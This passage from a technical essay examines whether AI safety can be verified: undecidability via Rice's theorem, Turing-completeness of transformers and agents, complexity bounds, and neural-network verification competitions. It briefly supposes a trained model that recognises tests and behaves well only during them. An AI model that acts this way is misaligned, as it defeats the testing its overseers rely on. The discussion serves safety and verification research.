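This interpreter is not safe on every input, since the input program might consist of the single instruction OPEN. Moreover, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every input, whether the interpreter will open the safe. An input program can simulate any machine M on any input w and then execute OPEN, so such an algorithm would solve the halting problem. This is true even if the interpreter is only a page long and its programmers understand every line. Restricting the question to one particular program does not make it decidable here, because the inputs of an interpreter are arbitrary programs.

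If we delete the case for OPEN, the interpreter skips that instruction whenever it meets it. Pérez-Acle uses the same technique in his proofs, where an interpreter carries out or skips the external operations of the program it is running. The interpreter is still Turing-complete, because OPEN contributed nothing to any calculation. It also never opens the safe, on any input, because every pass through the loop carries out one case from the list and none of the remaining cases opens the safe.

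The proof requires checking only the interpreter's list of cases, perhaps a dozen of them, and not the input program. That program might contain OPEN a thousand times. It might even be a complete copy of the original interpreter that opens and closes a simulated safe, which would only change numbers in memory. Many other questions about what the trimmed interpreter does on a given input remain undecidable, including whether it ever stops.

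The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues works only if a superintelligence is both universal and able to perform a harmful operation. CSER proposes giving up universality. Removing the harmful operation often sacrifices less, since the system can still run any code.

One might instead keep the original interpreter and refuse any input program whose text contains OPEN. That check is sound as long as programs cannot create new instructions while they run. Many real languages allow this, often through a command named "eval", so a program could join "OP" to "EN" and execute the result, and the check would miss it.

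The proof for the trimmed interpreter is limited too, because it assumes that the compiler and hardware execute the program as written and that the interpreter has no other way to open the safe. If its output goes to somebody who knows the combination, deleting OPEN may achieve little. Whether real-world harm ever comes down to one identifiable instruction is a separate problem.

### A short program that nobody can certify yet

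CSER says that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle "takes deliberate effort". Pérez-Acle's simulations on 2.2 million random programs support this up to a point, since the obstruction he found arose in adversarial cases rather than typical ones. But a program can be hard to verify even if nobody designed it to be. A student might write the Goldbach program from earlier as an exercise. With the safe in place of the password, it looks for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. A Turing machine with 27 states can run this search.

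The conjecture was still open at the beginning of December 2026. The blog Explaining Science (2019, updated November 2026) describes it as neither proved nor disproved, and a workshop on AI and number theory at the American Institute of Mathematics listed it among big problems generally viewed as out of reach of current methods.

However, a close variant of the Goldbach program can now be proved safe. Instead of testing whether a number is prime, it tests whether the number has an odd number of prime factors, counting repeated factors. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra proved in September 2026 that every even number above 2 is the sum of two positive integers that pass this test. This is weaker than Goldbach's conjecture because every prime passes the test, but so do some numbers that are not prime, such as 8 (2 × 2 × 2).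 In 2024 the mathematician Alexander Mangerel had proved the weaker statement only for sufficiently large numbers, and only by assuming another unproved conjecture. The new proof needs neither restriction, and the proof checker Lean has confirmed it.

Something similar happened with the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. A finite calculation would reveal any counterexample, so here too one can write a program that opens the safe only if the conjecture is false. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Levent Alpöge announced on 20 November that he and Anthropic's model Claude had found a proof, which he released as about 17 million lines of code. Two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder,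 2026) describes the hypothesis as one of dozens of open problems solved within a few months. Unlike Rice's theorem, then, the claim that nobody can verify a particular program may be true one month and false the next.

A proof also has to be about the right statement. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture in Lean. The conjecture requires two primes that add up to exactly the target, but this version uses a subtraction that turns negative results into zero, so the primes 3 and 3 pass for every even number from 6 upwards. The checker accepted a proof of this version. When Karazoupis tested the pair on 999,998 targets with exact arithmetic, it was wrong for all but one. Anyone who attached this proof to the Goldbach program would have a machine-accepted certificate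 that has no bearing on the safe.

### Settling every five-state machine

People can sometimes settle every case in a finite part of an undecidable family. One such family consists of Turing machines with two symbols, blank and nonblank, and n states apart from the halting state, each started on a blank tape. Among those that halt, a busy beaver is one that leaves the most nonblank symbols on the tape. No algorithm can identify the busy beavers for every n.

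In their 2016 preprint, Alfonseca and colleagues used this problem to convey how hard containment would be. They supposed that the task was only to stop a program from behaving as a busy beaver. Even for n = 5, nobody knew the answer. The best machine then known, which Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock discovered in 1989, leaves 4,098 symbols after 47,176,870 steps. About 40 other machines with irregular behaviour were believed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. Since these machines are far simpler than everyday AI algorithms, Alfonseca and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume that a superintelligent machine with arbitrarily many states would be even harder to inspect.

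In July 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge solved the five-state case. It proved that the 1989 machine is the champion and that the remaining candidates never halt, and the whole proof was checked with the proof assistant Coq. A five-state machine's rule table has ten entries, each combining one of two symbols to write, one of two directions and one of six next states, so there are 24^10 possible tables, or about 63 trillion. Many of these are equivalent. The collaborators sorted most of the others with programs that each recognise one pattern of endless running and otherwise return "don't know", and they proved the hardest machines non-halting one at a time. In the terms used here, they combined several sound but incomplete verifiers until every machine was settled.

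A table of correct answers exists for any finite collection of programs, so the achievement was finding this one and proving it correct. No method can do the same for every n, and the difficulty rises steeply with n. The six-state record that Alfonseca and colleagues cite already runs for more than 10^36534 steps, and anyone who found the longest halting run for n = 27 could in principle settle Goldbach's conjecture.

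Their inference from size to difficulty looks doubtful in any case, because how hard a program is to verify seems to depend much more on how it was built and which property is being checked than on its size. Nobody can certify the Goldbach machine, which has 27 states, while the trimmed interpreter could be thousands of lines long and still have a one-paragraph proof.

### Behaviour and internal structure

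Rice's theorem covers only semantic properties, not structural ones such as which instructions a program's text contains or how many layers a neural network has. A simple algorithm can determine many structural properties.

A program's structure can still settle questions about its behaviour. The text of the trimmed interpreter shows that no case in the list opens the safe, which implies that the interpreter never opens it. The converse fails, because a program with OPEN after an endless loop also never opens the safe. Such exceptions are unavoidable, because no structural check can be both sound and complete for a non-trivial semantic property.

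Keeping a secret works in much the same way. Pérez-Acle considers the rule that a program must publish the same report whether a secret bit is 0 or 1, and shows that neither compliance nor violation is semi-decidable. He constructs two programs for any machine M and input w:

- One simulates M on w and publishes the secret bit if the simulation halts. It keeps the secret exactly when M never halts on w.
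- The other publishes 0 immediately if the secret bit is 0. If the bit is 1, it simulates M on w and publishes 0 only if the simulation halts. It gives the secret away exactly when M never halts on w, because one report then contains a 0 and the other stays empty.

But a program with no access to the secret complies, and one can often establish that it has no access from how it is connected to the rest of the system.

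The theorem's coverage also depends on what counts as behaviour. In Pérez-Acle's definition, an observer sees a program's actions and answers but not how long they take. A program that publishes the same report whether the secret bit is 0 or 1, but takes longer when it is 1, therefore complies with his rule, even though anyone who timed it could learn the bit. The property "answers request 0 within 1,000 steps" also depends on timing, so his theorem does not cover it. That property is decidable, by running the program for 1,000 steps.

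A structural property may still be undecidable for reasons other than Rice's theorem. Whether a program ever reaches line 40 is not a semantic property, since rearranging the lines can change the answer without changing what the program computes. But if the earlier lines simulate a machine M on input w, the program reaches line 40 exactly when M halts on w, so no algorithm can answer the question for every program. An algorithm also cannot recognise whether a program is the shortest one that does its job. If it could, a short program could use it to find a longer program that is the shortest for its job, and then run that program. The short program would then do the same job, which contradicts the longer one being the shortest.

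Some questions about AI systems concern internal structure, such as whether a model plans several steps ahead. Rice's theorem does not rule out detecting plans, because a planner and an enormous lookup table might give the same outputs. Plans may still be impossible to detect, but whether the problem is decidable is not a well-defined question until someone defines "planning" exactly enough for an algorithm to look for it. Melo and colleagues avoid this difficulty by defining alignment through outputs that a judge accepts, which makes it a behavioural property. People who worry about what a model is really pursuing, however, may have something internal in mind.

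### Frontier models are trained, not written to be provable

The pessimists' best reply is that all of this is true but doesn't help, because CSER's optimism depends on engineers writing code so that they can reason about it, and nobody writes a frontier model that way. Developers write a training procedure, which adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well. Those numbers don't come from a chain of design decisions that a proof could follow. Alfonseca and colleagues similarly say that machine learning makes it even harder to form assumptions about a system's eventual behaviour. CSER partly agrees. It denies only that prediction is impossible in principle, and it regards unintended consequences of complex programs as a great potential source of risk.

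The rejoinder fails as an argument from undecidability. A trained model with fixed weights is a program, and Rice's theorem applies to it in the same way whether a person or a training procedure produced it. The programs that defeat a verifier in the proofs mostly contain the verifier's own text and do the opposite of its verdict. Training could perhaps produce a model that recognises tests and behaves well during them. That would be a serious problem for testing, but recognising a test is very different from computing what a verifier will conclude from reading the model's weights.

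The five-state machines are evidence against the weaker claim that programs nobody designed seldom have proofs. The collection contains every possible rule table, so nobody designed those machines to be provable, and the last 40 or so looked irregular to the people who studied them. All of them turned out to have proofs. But a five-state machine has ten table entries, while a frontier model has billions of parameters. The Riemann proof is better evidence that machine-assisted search can produce proofs at a scale no person would attempt, but the mathematicians began with an exact statement, and nobody has an exact statement of "this chatbot is safe".

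The rejoinder is weakest for properties that do not depend on the model's trained weights. The proof about the trimmed interpreter holds for every input program, including any written by a trained model. Whatever model training produces, OPEN will do nothing, because people wrote the interpreter and left out the code for handling OPEN.

But many of the properties people care about do depend on the trained weights. One example is the requirement that a model never give anyone workable instructions for building a weapon. An interface that passes on whatever text the model produces does not enforce this, so a proof would have to be about the weights themselves. Rice's theorem does not rule out such a proof for a given model. Pessimists are right that nobody currently knows how to produce one for a frontier model, but that is an argument about the state of the art rather than a theorem.

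## Checking whether a real AI system is Turing-complete

The proof of Rice's theorem embeds a simulation of an arbitrary machine in a program, so it applies only to systems that can run such a simulation. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, notes that deployed language models have finite numerical precision and a fixed context window (the maximum text a model can process at once). They are therefore not Turing-complete in the sense the theorem requires, and Agarwal instead applies a result about how much computation a problem requires. This limits the undecidability result for which Großmann cites the paper. By contrast, *SoK* (2025), a survey of security problems in AI agents, calls predicting whether an agent will take a particular sensitive action "mathematically equivalent" to the halting problem.

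Both can be right, because an agent includes more than its model. Which one applies to a given system depends on whether there are limits on its input length, number of steps, memory, and arithmetic precision.

### A single pass through a network

A feed-forward network passes its input through a fixed series of layers, each of which multiplies and adds numbers and applies a simple function to the results. The number of operations is the same for every input, so the network always halts. Melo and colleagues point out that if the input has L bits, a verifier can run the network on all 2^L inputs and check each output. Verification is therefore decidable, but this method is impractically slow, since even a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has about 10^236 possible values.

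Current language models are transformers, which work on tokens (words or pieces of words). One forward pass turns the tokens in the context window into a probability for each possible next token. During the pass, a mechanism called attention gives each position in the text a weighted average of information from other positions. *Position* (Cui, Wei and He, 2026) treats a transformer with a fixed window and fixed precision as a function on a finite set of texts. Such a transformer does at most a fixed amount of work per token, and a large enough table could replace it.

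A finite system can still be hard to verify. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) proves that, with bounded inputs and finite arithmetic, establishing that a transformer never gives a certain output is co-NP-complete, even for two attention layers with a single attention mechanism in each. A problem is in NP if every "yes" case has a certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, and in co-NP if every "no" case has one. "Complete" means that the problem is among the hardest in its class. Here, a text that triggers the forbidden output is a short certificate of violation, since anyone can run the model on it. Nobody knows of a comparably short kind of certificate that works for every compliant transformer, and most complexity theorists expect that none exists.

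### Texts of unlimited length

Theorists often study transformers that accept texts of any length. Each pass still ends, so the halting problem doesn't arise within one, but verification can become undecidable because it must cover infinitely many texts.

*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) examines transformers that read a whole text and return one verdict, as a spam filter does. The satisfiability problem is to determine whether any text makes a given transformer answer "accept". Many verification tasks reduce to this problem, because a rule violation is a text that the transformer accepts but should have rejected. The problem is undecidable for idealised transformers with exact arithmetic, position information rich enough to include running sums, and "hard" attention, which uses only the highest-scoring positions.

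The proof is a reduction from a tiling problem. The text describes an arrangement of tiles, and the transformer checks whether neighbouring tiles match. Rows of tiles can record the successive steps of a Turing machine, so no algorithm can determine for every set of tiles whether a valid arrangement exists. The transformer only checks the record of a long computation, which the input supplies, and doesn't perform the computation. The problem stays undecidable even if the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.

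Deployed models use softmax attention, which gives every position some weight. *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) cites a 2026 result that verification is undecidable for softmax attention too, provided that precision is finite but unbounded. The result comes from *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025). It holds even for models with no information about word order, and its proof uses Hilbert's tenth problem, also the starting point for Brossard's proof of Rice's theorem.

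The idea is to let a text represent a candidate solution to an equation. Take x² − 2y² = 1, and let x be the number of a's in the text and y the number of b's. A text with three a's, two b's and an end marker has six positions:

1. Averaging over all positions gives the share of a's, 3/6.
2. Positions that hold an a keep this value, and all others change to 0. Averaging again gives (3 × 3/6)/6 = 9/36, which is x² divided by the square of the length.
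3. The same steps give 4/36 for y² and 1/36 for the constant 1.
4. The transformer accepts because 9/36 − 2 × 4/36 − 1/36 = 0.

A transformer built in this way accepts at least one text exactly when its equation has a solution in non-negative whole numbers, and no algorithm can decide whether every such equation has one. The construction needs only two attention layers, but it also needs numerical precision that grows with the length of the text. For a text of length n, the difference between a solution and a near miss can shrink to about 1/n², which arithmetic with a fixed number of bits eventually rounds away.

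Real hardware uses fixed-width arithmetic, which gives every number the same number of bits however long the text is. In their 2024 paper, Sälzer and colleagues prove that satisfiability is decidable under this restriction, essentially because position information must start repeating once the available values run out. They also prove that the problem is NEXPTIME-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in the class NEXPTIME, if the transformer may use arbitrary position encodings. NEXPTIME resembles NP, except that certificates may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Unlike NP-hardness, NEXPTIME-hardness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm without any unproved assumption.

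Bergsträßer and colleagues show that the complexity is even higher for transformers with a simpler mechanism, unique-hard attention, in which each position copies information from exactly one other position. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one text is EXPSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory. The result holds with fixed precision, but it applies to unique-hard attention, not softmax.

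Their hard cases rely on counting. The text consists of numbered tiles, and the transformer checks that the numbers go up by one and that each tile matches its neighbours, including the tile that last had the same number. This lets a transformer whose size grows only polynomially with n reject every text shorter than 2^(2^n) symbols and accept a longer one. For n = 10, the shortest accepted text has more than 10^308 symbols. Texts this long never occur in practice, and a developer can rule them out by capping the length of the input. The problem for bounded texts is still hard, since it is co-NP-complete.

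### When a model reads its own output

A language model generates text one token at a time, processing the text so far to produce each new token. This process is a loop, with the text as its memory. In chain of thought, the model writes intermediate steps before answering. If nothing limits the length of the chain, the amount of computation per question is unbounded.

*On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019) gave an early proof that a certain kind of transformer is Turing-complete, but it and later proofs relied on hard attention. In *Softmax Transformers Are Turing-Complete*, Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) gave the first proof for softmax attention with chain of thought. They showed that such a transformer can simulate a counter machine, which stores a few whole numbers, adds to or subtracts from them, and tests whether they are zero. Counter machines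 can compute anything a Turing machine can, and they suit transformers because softmax attention is good at counting tokens.

The theorem assumes that the chain may be arbitrarily long and that the attention scores are multiplied by the logarithm of the text's length. The model also needs information about the relative positions of tokens, because without it the construction works only for restricted inputs, such as repetitions of a single letter. The construction is also very slow. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, calculate that simulating t steps takes a chain exponentially long in t and precision proportional to t.

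Brösamle and Eckstein's own construction is closer to practice because it rounds numbers as real models do, and the length of the chain is proportional to the number of simulated steps. The model's depth and width must grow with the logarithm of the context length, but growth this slow requires few extra resources. They estimate that a common 16-bit number format would suffice for contexts of up to about 10^38 tokens. However, each model in the construction works only up to a time limit chosen in advance, so none of them is Turing-complete.

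Cui and colleagues make this objection to most of the literature. A proof that uses a larger window or higher precision for longer computations concerns a family of models, whereas a company deploys one. They place the theorem of Jiang and colleagues in this group, although its weights stay the same at every length, because its window and precision have to grow. For one fixed model, they argue, computing power depends mainly on what the surrounding software does when the text outgrows the window:

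- If it replaces old text with a summary of limited length, the system has a constant amount of memory. It cannot even check whether two arbitrarily long strings are identical.
- If it slides the window along the text, dropping one token at the front and adding one at the end, the system has as much memory as the input is long.
- If the model can read and write an external memory, the system can be Turing-complete.

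These cases also differ in what a verifier can decide. A system with constant memory is a finite automaton, and questions about which inputs it accepts are decidable. With a sliding window, a verifier can decide what happens on any particular input, because the system eventually halts or repeats itself. But by a standard result, no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary machine of this type accepts at least one input. Capping the combined length of the prompt and output therefore guarantees decidability, while capping only the window does not. If the model is deterministic, capping the combined length also keeps the problem in co-NP, since a violating prompt can still be checked quickly by running the model.

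### Adding tools and external memory

An agent is a model in a further loop, in which software passes the model's requests to tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and adds the results to the text. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that a single transformer with finite precision is not Turing-complete, even with chain of thought, because on long texts its position information starts to repeat and small attention weights round to zero. But they also prove that for any Turing machine, an agent built from such transformers, a memory and a few simple tools can do the same computation. Each cycle of the agent carries out one step of the machine.

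They also tested three existing models on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operations. At 30 operations, working step by step with an external memory raised accuracy by 18 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model. GLM4.5-air still got 216 of the 1,300 wrong as an agent. The theorem is about transformers with suitably chosen weights, and a trained model that makes mistakes does not simulate a Turing machine faithfully.

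For many agents this hardly matters, because they can run code. Cui and colleagues observe that a system able to execute Python programs is Turing-complete regardless of the model. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, show how little the model has to contribute. They call an agent unsafe on an input x if it ever asks its computing device to run a dangerous program, and they describe an agent that does the following:

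1. Ask the device to run a harmless program p on x.
2. If p returns a result, ask the device to run a dangerous program q.
3. Stop.

As with HaltHarm, the agent is unsafe on x exactly when p halts on x. So if p is an interpreter for arbitrary programs, no algorithm can determine for every x whether the agent is unsafe on x. The agent's own decisions are very simple, and the undecidability comes entirely from the tool.

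A limit on the agent's turns may not be enough. The agent in this example makes at most two requests, but the first may run forever. To make the problem decidable, the limit must also cover the time and memory used inside the tools. Franco and Gershenson prove that with bounds on context, values and running time, safety is decidable but PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. An agent that keeps overwriting a bounded memory can run for exponentially many steps, so even a known violation may take a very long time to replay.

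Many agents do have limits. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang et al., 2026) lists several popular agent frameworks that let developers cap the number of turns or iterations. Developers sometimes leave the cap out or put it in the wrong place. Hou and colleagues scanned 6,549 code repositories and confirmed 68 loops without an effective limit, in 47 projects. Those projects are less than 1% of the repositories, although the scan could find only loops that are visible in the source code. In one of the loops, the software keeps calling the model for as long as the model keeps requesting web searches.

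### Every physical computer is finite

The undecidability results all assume unlimited memory, which no real system has. Any question about the behaviour of a machine with bounded memory is decidable in principle, like the password question for m-bit programs. Rice's theorem alone therefore cannot establish a strict impossibility for a physical machine.

Melo and colleagues answer that the verifier would need a much bigger computer than the one it checks, and that computer would need a still bigger one to check it. One megabit of memory allows 2^1,000,000 states, while they suggest a practical limit of about 2^80. Listing every state is therefore impractical, but a cleverer method might exist.

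Pérez-Acle shows that no cleverer method works for every program. Suppose a checker correctly judges every program that must finish within T steps. If it reached its verdict early on the usual contrary program, that program would have time to do the opposite, so the checker must take roughly T steps itself. For programs with m bits of memory, this comes to about 2^m steps on some program whose text is only about m bits long. The checker also needs at least about as much memory as the programs it judges. For finite systems, the diagonal argument therefore shows that a checker for every program would take too long, rather than that it is impossible.

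Like the original, this argument is about the worst case, and it does not show that verifying any particular AI system takes a lot of computation. Finiteness also helps a great deal when there are few situations or steps to check. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that records a language model's action in every situation it can reach, then uses a program to check the resulting map and give an exact answer. The method requires a finite description of the environment and a model that keeps no memory between decisions and always chooses the same action in the same situation. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of verification methods, current verifiers can handle plans of 5 to 30 actions in bounded settings such as customer service, but not plans of 50 to 500 or more actions in open-ended settings such as software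 engineering. A step limit is therefore most useful to a verifier if it is low, because with a limit of a billion steps the problem is decidable but still infeasible to solve.

The table below shows whether safety is decidable for each kind of system. Even in a kind marked "undecidable", an individual agent may have a short proof of safety, as the interpreter without an OPEN instruction does.

| System | What has a ceiling | Exact verification |
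|---|---|---|
| One forward pass, bounded text | Text length and precision | Decidable but hard: co-NP-complete with two attention layers (*Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*) |
| One forward pass, text of any length | Precision only | Decidable but hard: NEXPTIME-hard in some settings (Sälzer and colleagues, 2024), EXPSPACE-complete for unique-hard attention (Bergsträßer and colleagues) |
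| One forward pass, text of any length | Neither text length nor precision | Undecidable, even with softmax attention (Sälzer and colleagues, 2025) |
| Chain of thought, capped context | Prompt and output together, and precision | Decidable but hard: co-NP-complete, as for one pass on bounded text |
| Agent with a step limit | Context, values and running time, including time inside tools | Decidable but hard: PSPACE-complete (Franco and Gershenson) |
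| Agent with no limit | Nothing | Undecidable (Franco and Gershenson) |

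## Estimating what exact verification costs when the system is finite

A language model with a capped context can receive only finitely many prompts, so a verifier could in principle try them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are (10^5)^1,000 = 10^5,000 possible prompts of exactly 1,000 tokens, a page or two of text. A computer that had run a billion billion prompts every second since the Big Bang would have finished fewer than 10^36 of them, and one a trillion times faster would have finished fewer than 10^48.

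But trying every prompt is only one method. A program that ignores its prompt and prints "hello" also has 10^5,000 possible prompts, and we can verify what it does without trying any of them. To estimate how much computation exact verification needs, we have to ask whether a more efficient method exists, and for which systems.

### A time limit makes the question decidable, not quick

Suppose a computer stops every program after T steps. A verifier can then find out whether a program opens the safe in that time by running it. Pérez-Acle's budget theorem, outlined above, shows that a verifier D that is right about every program cannot always be faster by reading the code instead. The contrary program runs D on its own text, with the limit T, and opens the safe only if D outputs "permitted". If D finishes with time to spare, the program does the opposite of what D predicted, so D is wrong.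 If D takes all T steps, time runs out before the program can open the safe, and D can correctly output "permitted".

Running D inside another program adds some overhead, so on an ordinary computer the bound is T divided by a constant that depends on D. The program is short because it contains only D's code, a few fixed instructions and the number T. If T = 10^30, writing T takes 31 digits, but D would still need something like 10^30 steps to judge the program. Unlike most results about hard problems, the budget theorem does not assume that P ≠ NP, the unproved conjecture that some problems with easily checked solutions have no polynomial-time algorithm.

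A sandbox is a sealed environment in which a program can run without affecting anything outside. Running a program there for T steps, and blocking the safe if the program tries to open it, takes about T steps of computation. Pérez-Acle deduces that an always-correct check of the code takes at least a constant fraction of that on some program. A check that is much faster on every program must therefore sometimes abstain or make a mistake. He proves the same bound for checking whether a program keeps a secret and whether it answers requests by a deadline.

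By a similar argument, D needs at least about as much memory as the programs it checks. The contrary program uses only a fixed amount more memory than D. If D used far fewer than m bits to check every program with m bits of memory, the contrary program would be one of them, and D would be wrong about it.

But the verifier need not be much bigger than the systems it checks, as Melo and colleagues suggested. Simulating an m-bit program for 2^m steps takes about m extra bits for the step counter, so roughly twice the memory is enough. The main obstacle is the time it takes to run 2^m steps.

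Perhaps a program's author could supply a short proof instead, but whether that is always possible is an open question. If compliance and violation within T steps always had short proofs that were quick to check, every problem solvable in exponential time would be in NP.

### Computations without a shortcut

Some authors argue that advanced AI is unpredictable because nobody can shorten its computation, so the only way to learn what it will do is to run it. Stephen Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility. The 2026 article on neurodivergent influenceability makes this kind of claim about every sufficiently expressive AI system.

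The budget theorem supports a weaker claim, that no single method shortens every computation. It doesn't show that any particular computation can't be shortened. A program that adds 1 to a counter a trillion times takes at least a trillion steps, but anyone can give the result immediately. Even the contrary program is predictable, because D is always right and so the program never opens the safe within the time limit. A second verifier with this fact built in could answer immediately.

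A computation that nobody can shorten may still be provably safe, as when it runs on the interpreter without an OPEN instruction. If safety does depend on such a computation, one can run it in a sandbox first. A single run is feasible for a language model with a cap on its output, and the difficulty lies in covering 10^5,000 prompts.

### Why exact answers about neural networks are hard

The contrary program has to run the verifier, which a small network that labels images cannot do, so the evidence that such networks are hard to verify comes from a different result. Many networks consist of ReLU ("rectified linear unit") neurons, each of which adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, and 0 otherwise. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues, who built a verification tool called Reluplex, proved that determining whether a ReLU network can violate a simple linear requirement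 is NP-complete. Agarwal relies on this result.

The problem is hard because ReLU networks can encode logic puzzles. In the puzzle 3-SAT, one must set variables to true or false so that every clause in a list holds, where a clause looks like "A or not-B or C". It is a standard NP-complete problem. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe test networks that encode 3-SAT with one neuron for each clause and two for each variable. With 1 for true and 0 for false, such an encoding can work like this:

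- **Clauses.** For "A or not-B or C", add A, 1 − B and C, subtract the sum from 1 and apply ReLU. The result is 0 if the clause holds and 1 if it fails.
- **Variables.** For each variable x between 0 and 1, compute ReLU(x) − 2 × ReLU(x − 0.5). The result is 0 only if x is exactly 0 or 1, which excludes in-between values such as 0.5.

Some input makes all these results 0 exactly when the puzzle has a solution. So a fast, exact verifier for ReLU networks would solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, and therefore also every other problem in NP.

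A violation has a short certificate, which is a list of which neurons are on (positive) and which are off. Once the list is fixed, the network reduces to a linear formula, and standard methods can quickly check whether a violating input exists. Proving compliance means ruling out a violation for every list, and n neurons have 2^n lists. The networks in ACAS Xu, a well-known test set, advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each has only 300 neurons, but that allows about 10^90 lists. The first attempts to verify them took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds per attempt, so its entrants could not go through the lists one by one.

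### Bounding all inputs at once

The best tools combine two techniques. Bound propagation carries a range of possible values through the network, layer by layer. Branch and bound splits the problem into smaller cases wherever the resulting bounds are too loose. The formula given above for variables is a network small enough to show both techniques. Let y = ReLU(x) − 2 × ReLU(x − 0.5), and suppose y must stay below 0.8 for every x from 0 to 1.

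1. For x from 0 to 1, the first ReLU is at most 1 and the second is at least 0. So y is at most 1, which is not enough.
2. Split the range in half. For x from 0 to 0.5, the first ReLU is at most 0.5 and the second is 0, so y is at most 0.5.
3. For x from 0.5 to 1, the bound is still 1, so split again. From 0.5 to 0.75, y is at most 0.75. From 0.75 to 1, the second ReLU is at least 0.25, so y is at most 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

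These three pieces prove that the requirement holds for infinitely many inputs without running the network on any of them. The first attempt failed because it used a separate range for each neuron, which left out how the two neurons are connected. The first neuron reaches 1 only when the second reaches 0.5, and then y is 0.

Tools such as α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 and 2026 competitions, reduce this looseness by propagating linear formulas. Both neurons are on in the upper half of the example, so such a tool can derive y = 1 − x and needs no second split. It can also split on whether a neuron is on or off, which helps when a network has thousands of inputs. Every bound is sound, and with exact arithmetic and enough splitting the method eventually reaches a definite answer for any ReLU network, though the number of pieces may grow exponentially.

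### What the 2025 and 2026 competitions reached

The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 tasks, each with a network, a requirement and a time limit. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of them (94%), proving compliance in 1,982 and finding a violation in 1,182. Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. A deliberately simple entry searched for violations and then propagated bounds without splitting. It ran on a machine without a graphics processor and proved compliance in only 544 tasks.

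The networks and requirements varied widely:

| Network | Parameters | What the tools had to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier (safeNLP) | About 4,000 | Rewordings of a sentence keep the same classification |
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | About 13,000 | The advice is acceptable throughout a range of flight situations |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Tiny changes to an image leave its label unchanged |
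| Image classifier (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | Changes to between one pixel and all 150,528 leave the label unchanged |

The most common requirement is local robustness, meaning that no sufficiently small change to a given input alters the answer. A proof of local robustness covers a huge number of images, but all of them look almost identical to the original. The largest network also had only 18 tasks, some of which involved changing a single pixel.

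Verification of transformers is much further behind. The designers of the two vision transformers limited them to two or three narrow layers because larger ones are so difficult to verify. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists the same two transformers and the same 138-million-parameter maximum, so neither limit changed in a year.

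The sentence classifier comes closest to a chatbot. Its tasks include recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. But a separate language model first converts each sentence into the 30 numbers that the classifier receives, and the proof doesn't cover that model.

Software can also give wrong results even when the method it implements is sound. The tool in fourth place, NeuralSAT, had 94 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while α,β-CROWN had one. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but real networks round their numbers. Ladner and colleagues note that a counterexample at the edge of a requirement may appear or disappear depending on how the network is run.

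### Proofs about small transformers

Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network computes its answers, may provide shorter proofs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross and colleagues, 2024) tried this on transformers with a single attention layer, trained to output the largest of K numbers. The goal was to prove a lower bound on each model's accuracy.

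The obvious proof is to run the model on every possible list. That takes about 17 million runs for four numbers between 0 and 63, and more than 10^36 for twenty. But if attention picks out the largest number and the rest of the model copies it to the output, a proof can check this mechanism on small groups of numbers and derive a bound for all lists. Gross and colleagues wrote proofs that relied on different amounts of understanding of the model and found preliminary evidence that more understanding makes a proof shorter.

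*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using the method to grade explanations of a network. The verifier receives the weights and an explanation, and must prove any bound it returns. A poor explanation therefore leads to a weak bound or a long proof rather than a false guarantee.

The main obstacle is that no explanation accounts for the weights exactly. Each leaves small errors with no pattern, and a worst-case proof has to assume that they all push in the harmful direction. These errors compound from step to step and weaken the bound. The models in the experiment also lacked the MLP layers that ordinary transformers have between their attention layers.

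More recent work covers larger models but gives up some certainty. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) includes GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. It tests whether the predicted next token stays the same under small changes to the numbers that represent a text. At one size of change, the method certified 40% of cases. It relies on a safety factor chosen by experiment. A factor of 1.5 certified 54% but produced some false certificates, while a factor of 2 produced none in 450 checks. These checks are good evidence but not a proof. The changes are also so small that the range probably contains no other actual text.

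### Agarwal's trilemma

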